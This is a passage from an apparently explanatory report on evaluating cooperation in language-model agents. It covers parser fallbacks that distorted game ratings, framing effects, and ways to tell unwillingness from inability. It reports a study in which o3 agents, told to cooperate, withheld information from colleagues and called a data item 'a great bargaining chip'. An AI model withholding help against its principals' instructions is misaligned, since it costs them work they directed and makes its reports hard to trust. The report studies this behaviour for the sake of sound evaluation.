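The three models with many invalid moves have the three highest ratings in the clue game and the three lowest in the bluffing game. The supposed trade-off may therefore have largely reflected whether the models answered. The first version included a robustness check that recomputed the correlation seven times, leaving out a different model each time, and the result held. This check could not have caught the problem, because at least two of the three models with many invalid moves remained in every recalculation.

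Models that answered every time also received distorted ratings, because some of their opponents did not answer. If a model cooperates in all 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that returns only empty replies, the opponent gets 75 points and the model gets none. Under the first version's rating formula, that defeat lowers the model's rating by 16 points if the two started with equal ratings.

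In the bluffing game, the fallback was to claim 1 and to challenge any claim of 5 or 6. A player facing it could collect 3 points a round by claiming 2, 3 or 4. A player that bluffed up to 6 lost a point each time, gaining 3 for the higher claim and losing 4 for being caught. A model's rating therefore depended partly on how well its usual play did against a fixed rule in the parser. Deleting the silent model from the leaderboard would not correct the other models' ratings, which would still include their games against it.

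When Pechon-Elkins and Chun left out every model with less than 50% valid moves in a game, only four models had usable ratings in both the clue game and the bluffing game. The correlation between the two games shrank to −0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to 0.85. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match or reversal would have a *p*-value of 2/24, or 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correlation between the bluffing game and the prisoner's dilemma went from −0.82 to 0.04, with five models. They had to drop the first version's conclusion that the games measure distinct skills, because the valid data can neither support nor refute it.

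The auction was supposed to provide separate evidence that the four games measured more than general strategic competence. As a test of discriminant validity, ratings in the games should have correlated only weakly with ratings in the auction, and the first version reported correlations close to zero. But when a model gave no usable bid, the fallback was half its value, which is also the equilibrium bid when two bidders draw their values at random from 0 to 100. A model that returned nothing therefore scored as an ideal bidder, and 88.8% of Kimi K2's auction replies were unusable. When a model did answer but the parser couldn't read the structured answer, it took the first number in the text as the bid, which overwrote between 1% and 11% of the bids of three models. The near-zero correlations could not be reproduced.

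In the word game, the software gave both players the same score in every game, so every game was a draw whatever the models did, and every model ended up with a rating of exactly 1500. The first version attributed these ratings to coordination being trivially easy for current models. The parser could also enter the literal word "word" when a reply was unusable, and players were recorded as agreeing on "word" in 62 games, making it the second most common match. The first version's conclusion was still roughly right. In the 264 games where the parser could read every move, 99.6% of pairs found a common word, 63% of them in the first round.

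### A false convergence

The first version reported as its main result that when players held a low number (1, 2 or 3), their bluff rate fell from 52% in the first two rounds to 35% in the last two, close to an equilibrium rate of 34%. This looked like evidence that the models were learning about their opponents.

The first version calculated the equilibrium for a game with different payoffs from the one the software ran. In the calculation, an unchallenged honest claim earned its face value and catching a bluff earned 3 points. The software awarded 3 points for the higher claim, 1 for a tie, and 4 for catching a bluff. This difference affects when a challenge is worthwhile. In both games, a challenger loses 2 points for a false accusation. If *p* is the probability that a claim is a bluff, a challenge breaks even when 3*p* = 2(1 − *p*), or *p* = 2/5, under the payoffs used in the calculation,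 and when 4*p* = 2(1 − *p*), or *p* = 1/3, under those in the software.

In the exact equilibrium of the programmed game, a player always bluffs when holding 1 or 2 and only then. The bluff rate is therefore 67% across the three low numbers and 33% across all six. The old figure of 34% was meant to describe low numbers only, so it is close to 33% by coincidence.

Missing replies made the coincidence more convincing. The fallback move recorded in place of a missing reply was never a bluff, so it lowered the recorded bluffing rate, to 34% in the last two rounds. Among real replies, the rate over successive pairs of rounds was 57%, 64%, 60%, 48% and 52%. These rates don't move steadily toward 67%, and they never come close to 34%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could not reproduce the original fall from 52% to 35%, with or without the fallback moves.

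Even if the average bluffing rate had matched the equilibrium rate, it would have been weak evidence of strategic reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in 73% of low-number rounds, which is near the equilibrium rate. But it bluffed in 50% of rounds when it held a 1 and in 88% when it held a 3, whereas a player in equilibrium never bluffs with a 3. After the audit, the models that answered still differed widely in how often they bluffed, from 11% for GPT-4o-mini to 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5, although a separate experiment showed that bluffing also depends on the prompt's wording.

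The theoretical prediction for the prisoner's dilemma was also wrong. The first version described games of 7 to 15 rounds whose maximum length the players knew, so the usual argument from a known last round predicted constant defection. That argument didn't apply, because the software ran 15 rounds every time and showed players only the current round number.

### Fallbacks in other studies

Studies commonly record an unreadable reply as a defection. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) both do this after one retry, although both are about how easily simulation results change. The first calls this fallback conservative because it avoids dropping failed episodes. It is also conservative in that it can't make a model look more cooperative than its replies were. But it can bias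 comparisons. If one prompt format produces more unreadable replies than another, the fallback alone will make the models look less cooperative under that format.

If few moves are fallbacks, they have little direct effect on a cooperation score. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) allowed two further attempts before entering a defection as the fallback, and flagged any run in which more than 2% of moves were fallbacks. At that rate, fallbacks can directly lower a cooperation score by at most 2 percentage points, too little to explain a large difference. They found no fallbacks for the one model whose individual decisions they had kept. For the other five models, they could not report how the fallback rate varied between conditions, because the released tables didn't include it.

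Failures also tend to cluster, so one overall rate can hide a serious problem. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), formatting errors were much more frequent in the first round, the opposite of Kimi K2's pattern. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested models on positions from the board game Ludo. Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the dice would carry a piece past the finish. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test based on Chinese chess, Mistral Large 3 lost 1.1% of its trials through invalid or missing commands in one setting and 93.8% in another that gave it less information about the board. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both settings, so the problem persists but is smaller for some recent models.

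A model can fail to follow the answer format and still make a readable choice. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept to the requested one-line format in only 32.1% of 685 replies, yet the parser recovered an answer from every one. A legal move may still be a poor one. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested two small models on a new strategy game. When they answered freely, about 98% of their decisions were malformed or illegal, and they won no games. When the harness offered them only legal moves, they made no invalid moves but still lost most of their games to a player that chose at random. The evaluator therefore needs separate figures for validity and skill.

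### A procedure for checking the log

1. **Play the game with an agent that returns nothing.** Its score shows what the fallbacks earn on their own. The same check is useful outside games: *τ-bench* tests customer-service agents, and an agent that did nothing passed 38% of its airline tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In some of those tasks the right response was to refuse a refund, which left the database unchanged. In the prisoner's dilemma described above, the silent agent would have beaten every partner that cooperated throughout.

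2. **Keep every raw reply**, with the reason the model stopped and the move the parser recorded. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could find their error because they had kept the replies.

3. **Mark each move as valid or invalid.** It helps to separate empty replies, truncated replies, illegal moves and moves that the parser misread, because they have different remedies. Forbidden moves are a useful warning sign. In the bluffing game, players were told never to claim less than their own number, yet 25.9% of the logged claims did so, and almost all of those came from the fallback. The evaluator should also check that the labels have the right meaning. In Han and colleagues' game, "Option A" is defection, and they confirmed this by comparing the recorded penalties with the payoff table.

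4. **Report missing data as missing**, by model, game and round. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) does this for a card game: one model named an illegal move 21 times in 135,319 decisions, and the harness replaced each with a random legal one. When failures are that rare, the choice of fallback hardly matters. When they are common, the evaluator should give the cooperation rate in valid replies, together with the lowest and highest rates that the missing moves allow, and recalculate ratings without the games that a silent opponent affected. If the conclusion changes between those limits, the games need to be run again.

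5. **Recompute the equilibrium for the game as implemented.** The payoffs, the number of rounds and what the players know should all come from the program and the actual prompts, since the description in a paper may be out of date. Even the prompts can be wrong: in the clue game, a message told both players that they had earned a point when the software had given it to only one of them.

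## Separating unwillingness to help from inability

Suppose the log is accurate, and one of the five purchasing agents left a colleague's request for a budget figure unanswered. The agent may have decided to withhold the figure, overlooked the request among forty other messages, or failed to work out how to send the figure. Each of these lowers the cooperation score by the same amount, but a bonus for sharing is an obvious remedy only for deliberate withholding.

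High scores are ambiguous too. As noted earlier, an agent may cooperate only because it hasn't worked out how to profit from defecting.

### GPT-4 and a partner that takes turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and four other models of its time play many kinds of two-player game for ten rounds each. Each model's score was its own points divided by the most it could have earned. GPT-4 scored 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family and 0.80 in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes (also called Bach or Stravinsky).

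The prisoner's dilemma result doesn't mean that GPT-4 cooperated well. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and the partner got nothing. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected for the rest of the game, which earned it 90 points. If it had forgiven the partner and kept cooperating, it would have earned only 72, but the two players together would have earned 154 instead of 100.

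The evidence is mixed on whether GPT-4 defected out of calculation. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the partner would defect only once, it defected in every round, as a competent selfish player would. When they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating. But it didn't change its behaviour in the last round, or when they varied the chance that the game would continue. Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may lack long-term planning and fall back on defection when uncertain. If so, it chose the game-theoretic move without the reasoning that justifies it.

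In the Battle of the Sexes, a match gave 10 points to the player who preferred that option and 7 to the other, and a mismatch gave neither player any points. The scripted partner alternated between the options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 always chose its favourite, so the two matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 scored 50 points. It would have scored 85 by taking turns. Refusing to switch can help against a partner who eventually gives in, but this partner kept alternating, so GPT-4 lowered its own score too.

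When asked, GPT-4 predicted the partner's moves correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was only watching two other players. Akata and colleagues then asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 began taking turns from round 5, and the share of matched rounds rose from 50% to 80%. It could already predict the partner and was willing to give way, but it didn't use the prediction without the extra question. An evaluator who had seen only its play without that question might have wrongly called the model selfish or incapable.

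In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against the predict-first version earned more in the Battle of the Sexes. Their scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not differ detectably, although joint cooperation rose slightly.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this prompt to help more in the turn-taking game than in the prisoner's dilemma. Under certain assumptions about how agents learn, predicting the partner's next move and choosing the best reply is enough to eventually reach an equilibrium of the single round, but generally not enough to sustain patterns that depend on future payoffs. Turn-taking needs only a single-round equilibrium, because matching the partner is the best reply in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best immediate reply to expected cooperation is defection,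 so a predict-first agent may defect because it looks only one round ahead.

More recent models coordinate better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play single-round games without messages. They told each model to maximise its own reward and that the other player was a copy of it. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best joint outcome in four, but in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the Battle of the Sexes it got only about halfway there from the equilibrium.

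Several small open models did well when the two players had to choose the same option, but worse than the equilibrium when they had to choose different ones. Identical copies tend to reason the same way and so make the same choice, as in the ball-collecting game described earlier.

### Cooperation that comes from confusion

Economists have found misleadingly high scores in people too. In a public goods game, a selfish player who understands the rules contributes nothing, yet people usually contribute. In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban had people play with computers, so that a contribution could not benefit any other player. People still contributed, and comparing the two games suggested that confusion caused about half of all cooperation in the standard one. They acknowledge that some players may instead have wanted to save the experimenter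 money.

A later study, *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, also found that most players were confused about the payoffs when their groupmates were computers. Most players said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves.

The dispute continues, partly because people can pass a quiz without understanding the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, discuss two experiments in which players had to answer a quiz on the incentives correctly before they could start. The experimenters estimated that 2.5% of players misunderstood the game in the first experiment and 4% in the second. But in the second, 74% of players who had passed the quiz got a different comprehension question wrong.

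Language models show the same gap between answering questions and playing. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) quizzed six models on the rules and other instructions, and every model answered perfectly. They then used a *harmony game*, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma except that cooperating earns more points than defecting whatever the partner does. A player who cooperates earns 8 points instead of 7 if the partner cooperates, and 7 instead of 3 if the partner defects.

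The three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated in only about 60% of rounds. They reacted to the partner's reputation and earlier moves, neither of which should have mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet justified one defection by saying it guaranteed at least 7 points, but defecting could earn as few as 3. These models weren't defecting out of competent selfishness. Their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is also in doubt, since it may have been little more than copying a friendly partner.

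Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 cooperated in every round of the harmony game. An agent that always picks the friendly option would do the same, so this result has to be read together with the prisoner's dilemma results. In that game, the three models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous scripted partner and 18% with an exploitative one, so their choices depended on how the partner played.

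In the last round against the generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. Sonnet 4.6's cooperation is better evidence of willingness than 3.5 Sonnet's because Sonnet 4.6 had shown that it understood the payoffs. Its cooperation could still be a habit of returning favours.

An agent can also cooperate steadily because it isn't following how the game develops. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a ten-round public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. People's contributions usually fall as they learn what the others do, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models didn't cut their contributions even when the prompt announced the final round. Teo suggests that they recall a typical level of play for that kind of game and do not work out what to do in the one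 they are playing. The models could seem more public-spirited than people if an evaluation looked only at average contributions.

### An experiment in which helping is free

Removing the temptation can help narrow down the causes of a low score. Yadav, Black and Sourbut did this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where groups of o3 agents did much worse than groups of the weaker o3-mini. Ten agents running on the same model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what.

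On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. Sending is free, and the sender keeps a copy. A finished task adds $10,000 to the account of the agent that submits it, so sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own earnings. A purely selfish agent would therefore have no reason to help or to refuse. But every agent is instructed to cooperate with the others and maximise the revenue of the whole system, so an agent that follows its instructions should always help.

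To set a ceiling, Yadav and colleagues wrote a program that requests every missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits every task as soon as it can. It needs one round to ask and another to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about

10 × 2 × (20 / 2) = 200 tasks.

The program averaged 204, because copies of the pieces spread through the group and agents sometimes already have what they need.

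They then ran two further versions of the experiment. In one, software sends out all the requests, and the agents only have to answer them and submit tasks. Yadav and colleagues treat a poor result here as a failure of cooperation. In the other, software answers every request immediately and truthfully, and the agents only have to ask and submit. They treat a poor result there as a failure of competence. The table gives finished tasks as a percentage of the 204:

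| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |

When software made the requests, the Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro groups both came close to the ceiling, so their agents were evidently willing and able to answer. Much of their earlier shortfall came from not requesting information thoroughly or promptly. The two OpenAI models, by contrast, did well when software answered for them and very badly when they had to answer a full set of requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models were withholding information.

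### Did o3-mini withhold information?

For o3-mini, that conclusion is doubtful. When the agents did everything themselves, they answered 94.6% of requests, which suggests they were not refusing to help. Taking over the requests should have made the agents' work easier, but their output fell by about two thirds.

Yadav and colleagues' more detailed figures suggest that automation changed the task. Messages per finished task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, and total messages per run rose from roughly 450 to 820. The agents still answered 76.5% of requests, but they submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they had all four pieces, down from 95.4%. Submitting such a task requires no sharing, and an agent that fails to do so loses revenue for itself and the group. The number of requests may have distracted the agents.

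The lower answer rate still matters, because each task needs four pieces. If every piece depended on a single request and the answers were independent, an agent would get all four 80% of the time at the original rate (0.946<sup>4</sup>) and 34% of the time at the lower one (0.765<sup>4</sup>). This calculation exaggerates the effect, since the software repeats its requests and asks several holders. But even a large effect wouldn't show that the agents were unwilling to help, because they could have overlooked requests in a crowded inbox.

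The answer rate may not have fallen. Elsewhere in the paper, a comparison of shorter and longer games lists a rate of 70.5% for what appear to be the same original runs, with the same average of 102.8 tasks. If 70.5% is the correct baseline, o3-mini answered a slightly larger share of requests after automation.

Yadav and colleagues also searched the private notes that agents write each round for talk of withholding or bargaining. They found it in 39.3% of o3's notes, including one where an agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", but in only 0.1% of o3-mini's. The case for unwillingness is therefore much stronger for o3. But o3's agents submitted fewer than half of the tasks they could have finished, both in the original runs and when requests were automated. When software answered requests for them, they submitted all of those tasks. Some of o3's failure seems to have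 come from handling several jobs at once, or perhaps from distrust, since agents could falsify the pieces they sent and the recipient would bear the penalty.

A high score with automated requests is good evidence that agents are willing and able to answer, but a low score has several possible causes. An evaluator could separate them by varying only the number of requests. If agents answer nearly every request when they receive three a round but miss many when they receive thirty, overload is the more likely explanation.

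### Three remedies

If agents fail for different reasons, different remedies should help them. Yadav and colleagues tried three:

- **A protocol** told agents to request everything they needed, send what others asked for and submit tasks as soon as possible.
- **A bonus** paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task.
- **Limited visibility** hid the other agents' earnings, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier private notes.

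| Model | Protocol | Bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that the protocol helps agents that lack competence, while the bonus helps those that lack willingness. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. But o3-mini, which had supposedly been withholding help too, gained less from the bonus than from either of the other remedies. GPT-5-mini, also in the withholding group, finished 99.3% more tasks with the protocol and 74.5% more with the bonus.

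Even o3's improvement with the bonus was not simply due to greater willingness to cooperate. Its answer rate rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the share of completable tasks it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%, although the bonus did not reward submitting. An intervention can improve results without showing what caused the problem. The bonus may have drawn attention to sharing as well as rewarding it, and limiting visibility changed three things at once.

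The correlation of 0.16 between general capability and group performance also needs caution. Yadav and colleagues measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They tested only eight models, all since replaced by newer ones. With so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

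### Checking understanding, partners and reference scores

Evaluators should first ask comprehension questions about both the rules and the consequences of moves. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) asked models about the rules and history of a prisoner's dilemma, and revised the prompt until Llama 2 answered well. Llama 2 had trouble adding up past moves and points, so the researchers put the totals in the prompt. Without those totals, evaluators could have mistaken poor arithmetic for a decision about whether to cooperate.

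The questions should be asked in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking them can change how the model plays. GPT-4 started taking turns only after Akata and colleagues had asked it for predictions. De Melo and colleagues collected explanations from the older models in separate runs for a similar reason.

Since a model can pass a quiz and still play badly, it should also play a control game such as the harmony game. Swapping the options is another useful control. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) includes two versions of the Battle of the Sexes, with the players' preferences reversed in the second, so an agent that always picks option A will look stubborn in one and generous in the other. Some weak models do this. Akata and colleagues excluded several small ones that chose the first option listed more than 95%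 of the time.

Scripted partners let an evaluator attribute a result to one agent. In a group of ten copies of a model, one agent's late reply delays the others, and their confusion then affects the first agent. An evaluator could instead place one model among nine programs that ask, answer and submit perfectly, and record how often the model does each. Teo used an even simpler method, telling a model what the others contribute on average and recording its response.

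The experiments with people suggest a further test, in which the evaluator tells the agent that its partners are programs with nothing to gain. If the agent is just as generous as before, concern for its partners probably doesn't explain its generosity. However, most scripted partners don't adapt as a real colleague would, so they help to diagnose an agent but don't show how well a group will do.

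**A perfect-play ceiling** shows how much of the possible result a group achieved, but evaluators need to check that no group could exceed it. The ceiling of 204 tasks in the free-sharing experiment may be too low. Agents could apparently send pieces that nobody had requested, since some answer rates exceeded 100%. If every agent sent everything it held to everyone in the first round, all ten could finish two tasks in each of the remaining 19 rounds, for a total of 380 tasks. The 204 is better understood as the result of answering every request perfectly.

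Comparisons must also use the same measure throughout. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the group to 20 agents, o3-mini's output relative to perfect play barely changed, from 50% to 47%. The share of completable tasks that it submitted appeared to fall from 95.4% to 46.8%, but the second figure equals its total output of 187 tasks divided by 400, which is a different measure.

A score also needs a lower reference point. Sinishaw and colleagues place a pair's joint payoff *a* on a scale from the worst possible outcome *W*, through the equilibrium *N* with the lowest joint payoff, to the best outcome *O*:

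- (*a* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*
- (*a* − *N*) / (*N* − *W*) if *a* is below *N*

The scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 at the equilibrium. A score well above 0 doesn't always require skill. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents that choose by coin toss earn an average of 4.5 points in total. The equilibrium total is 2 and the best total is 6, so they score 0.63. The same agents would score only 0.03 in Akata and colleagues' version of the Battle of the Sexes. Random play is therefore worth running in every game for comparison. When the best possible result can't be calculated, as in the shared coding tasks in *CooperBench* (2026), the result of an agent working alone can serve as the reference.

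## Changing the wording and the story while the payoffs stay the same

A model can understand the payoffs, play competently and still choose differently when the evaluator renames the game. *Framing* is the wording and story around a game's payoffs. To measure its effect, an evaluator keeps the payoffs fixed and changes something else, such as the name of the game, the relationship between the players, the order of the options or the language of the prompt. If the cooperation rate then changes by more than chance would explain, the payoffs can't be the reason. This matters to the company with five purchasing agents because its agents will be reading invoices and messages from colleagues, not a payoff table.

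### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in 2004, students played the same repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of two names, the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. Coconote's *Pre-Read Week 6* (2025), a set of study notes on the experiment, lists 48 male Stanford undergraduates and seven rounds. About two thirds of the players cooperated under the Community name and about one third under the Wall Street name. Dormitory staff who knew the students failed to predict who would cooperate. Israeli pilot trainees showed the same pattern in a five-round version. In a further study, people asked to guess the effect of the name underestimated it, so an evaluator's feeling that a change of wording is harmless is weak evidence that it is.

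Later experiments have not always found the effect in the same direction. In *Social framing and cooperation*, Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2014) gave 188 participants in Zurich a public goods game under one of four names. Each player had 20 points. Players of the Wall Street Game expected the others to contribute 11.67 points on average, while players of the Community Game expected 10.56, the reverse of what Bernold and colleagues had predicted. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), a working paper on a game in which one player contributes before the others, found higher contributions under the Wall Street name. The published version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), reported lower contributions only when the Community name was paired with the neutral title "First Mover" for the player who went first.

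The same word can also have opposite effects in different countries. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) describes an experiment in which the label "community" raised contributions in Switzerland but lowered them in Germany, probably because *Gemeinschaft*, the German word for community, has unpleasant historical associations there. An evaluator who translates a prompt to compare languages may therefore also change the story.

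Eriksson and Strimling's experiments suggest that describing a game in neutral terms doesn't remove the effect of framing, at least with people. They described a public goods game without any label to 193 Americans, asked how much of 100 units each would contribute, and then asked what the game reminded them of. The 61% who thought of teamwork said they would contribute 55.9 units on average, and the rest 44.7. In a second group of 90 people, those who saw the game called "The Teamwork Game" offered 56.9 units, and those who saw it called "The Paying Taxes Game" offered 40.7. People who got no story seem to have supplied their own, with an effect about as large as that of a label. These were hypothetical choices, and the two groups took part at different times. But the result makes it risky to treat a bare payoff table as the "true" version of a game and every story as a distortion.

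### Four games crossed with five stories

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, varied payoffs and stories at the same time, which makes it possible to compare their effects. They used four games, all built from the numbers 10, 5, 3 and 2. The table shows a player's own points:

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the player cooperates | Only the player defects | Both defect |
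|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In snowdrift, a player does best by doing the opposite of the partner, and in the stag hunt by doing the same. In Prisoner's Delight, also called the harmony game, cooperating always gives the higher payoff. Lorè and Heydari combined each of the four games with each of five stories: a summit between two countries, a meeting between two chief executives, a negotiation over environmental policy, a talk between teammates who both want promotion, and a chat between friends. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which are all long out of date.

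GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in Prisoner's Delight. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain one such choice, it wrote that 2 points was more than 3. GPT-4 almost always cooperated in the stag hunt and Prisoner's Delight and almost always defected in the other two games, except in the story about friends, where it almost always cooperated in all four. LLaMA-2 mixed its choices more and, in three of the five stories, played each of the four games differently.

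To compare the influence of games and stories, Lorè and Heydari fitted a statistical model that predicts each choice from the game and the story. They then measured how much the prediction suffers, on average, when one of the nine is left out. Averaging and adding up their importance scores gives:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of a game | 0.003 | 0.158 | 0.056 |
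| Average score of a story | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| Sum of all nine scores | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-3.5 is highly sensitive to framing and that GPT-4 attends more to the structure of the game. This is right as a comparison within each model, since the story mattered about three times as much as the game for GPT-3.5 and about a third as much for GPT-4. But the scores from this method normally add up to the fit of the whole statistical model, where 1 is perfect prediction. If so, games and stories together explained hardly any of GPT-3.5's choices, and the five stories made far more difference to GPT-4, contributing 0.25 to its total compared with 0.04 for GPT-3.5. Evaluators should report the size of each influence as well as the ratio between them, because the ratio doesn't show this difference.

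Most of GPT-4's sensitivity came from the story about friends, which also changed the player's goal. The goal was the largest profit for the firm in the chief executive's prompt, but in the friend's prompt it was whatever would be "most beneficial for your friendship" and fit the player's values. Both goals were measured in points. An agent may cooperate with the friend only because its instruction is different. The options were also labelled "C" and "D" in every condition, the usual abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect", which a model trained on game theory texts could well recognise.

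### Six thousand stories about one dilemma

Five stories are a small sample, and any one of them may have an odd feature that drives the result. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, write stories around a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They varied three things:

- the topic (ten, including sport, business and world politics in different centuries)
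- the relationship between the players (allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances)
- the world (real or imaginary).

This makes 60 combinations, with 100 stories for each. To avoid repetition, the researchers gave the writing model one-line summaries of its earlier stories and told it to write something different. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 itself then read every story twice, once with cooperation as option A and once as option B, and made a single choice each time. The researchers instructed them to ignore any future consequences.

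As expected, cooperation was highest with allies and lowest with enemies. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral acquaintances in 61% and with enemies in 44%. Llama's rates were 54%, 49% and 40%. Topic mattered at least as much. In stories about twenty-first-century world politics, all three models cooperated in 70% to 75% of cases, while in stories about sport Llama cooperated in 26%, Claude in 44% and GPT-4o in 50%. Llama was slightly the most cooperative model in the politics stories and clearly the least cooperative in the sport stories, so a leaderboard based on either topic alone would have been misleading.

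Whether the story was set in the real world or an imaginary one had large effects on GPT-4o's cooperation, but these ran in opposite directions and cancelled out on average, so GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of cases in both settings. When the story was about allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated in 98% of cases in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one. An evaluator who tests one factor at a time and averages over the rest can miss this difference of 61 percentage points.

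Swapping the order of the options changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. The models usually cooperated less when cooperation was listed second, and GPT-4o's cooperation rate fell by more than 30 points in five combinations. Some of the individual reversals may be random, and asking the same question twice without swapping the options would show how many.

These choices were fairly predictable. Robinson and Burden trained a simple classifier to predict them from the topic, relationship, world and option order alone. It was right 74% of the time for Llama, 71% for Claude and 70% for GPT-4o, compared with about 53%, 55% and 59% for always guessing the model's more common choice. The models' reasoning often identified the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but their choices varied just as much in those cases. This is some evidence against the worry that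 a model which recognises the puzzle will merely repeat the same textbook answer whatever the story.

The design's weak point is the claim that the payoffs stayed the same. The stories didn't state any points, because Robinson and Burden wanted the models to respond to the situation rather than to a familiar payoff table. In their published example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan conditions. If both are strict, they achieve moderate success. If the IMF alone is flexible, it gains "a short-term advantage in terms of influence". A reader could reasonably think that moderate success is worth more, in which case the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma and cooperating requires no sacrifice. Some of the variation in results between stories may therefore come from differences in the payoffs the models inferred. To check, an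 evaluator could ask a separate copy of the model to rank each story's four outcomes for each player, and separately analyse the stories where the ranking doesn't match the intended game.

### One bluffing game in three wordings

Changing only the wording, with the points stated each time, avoids that problem. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, the corrected version of the study whose missing replies had counted as moves, did this with their bluffing game. The original wording was a short narrative about claims and challenges. A second prompt described the game in academic terms, and a third gave little more than the payoffs. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played ten games against a copy of themselves under each wording. The table shows how often they bluffed when holding a low number (1, 2 or 3):

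| Wording | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original narrative | 7.9% | 58.8% |
| Academic description | 67.4% | 58.9% |
| Bare payoffs | 65.0% | 57.7% |

Each figure is based on about 100 moves and has a standard error of 3 to 5 percentage points. Switching from the original to the academic wording had no detectable effect on Claude Haiku 4.5's rate but increased GPT-4o-mini's about eightfold, to almost exactly the equilibrium rate of 67%. An evaluator would have judged GPT-4o-mini much more honest than Claude Haiku 4.5 under the original wording, but would have found no clear difference between them under the academic wording.

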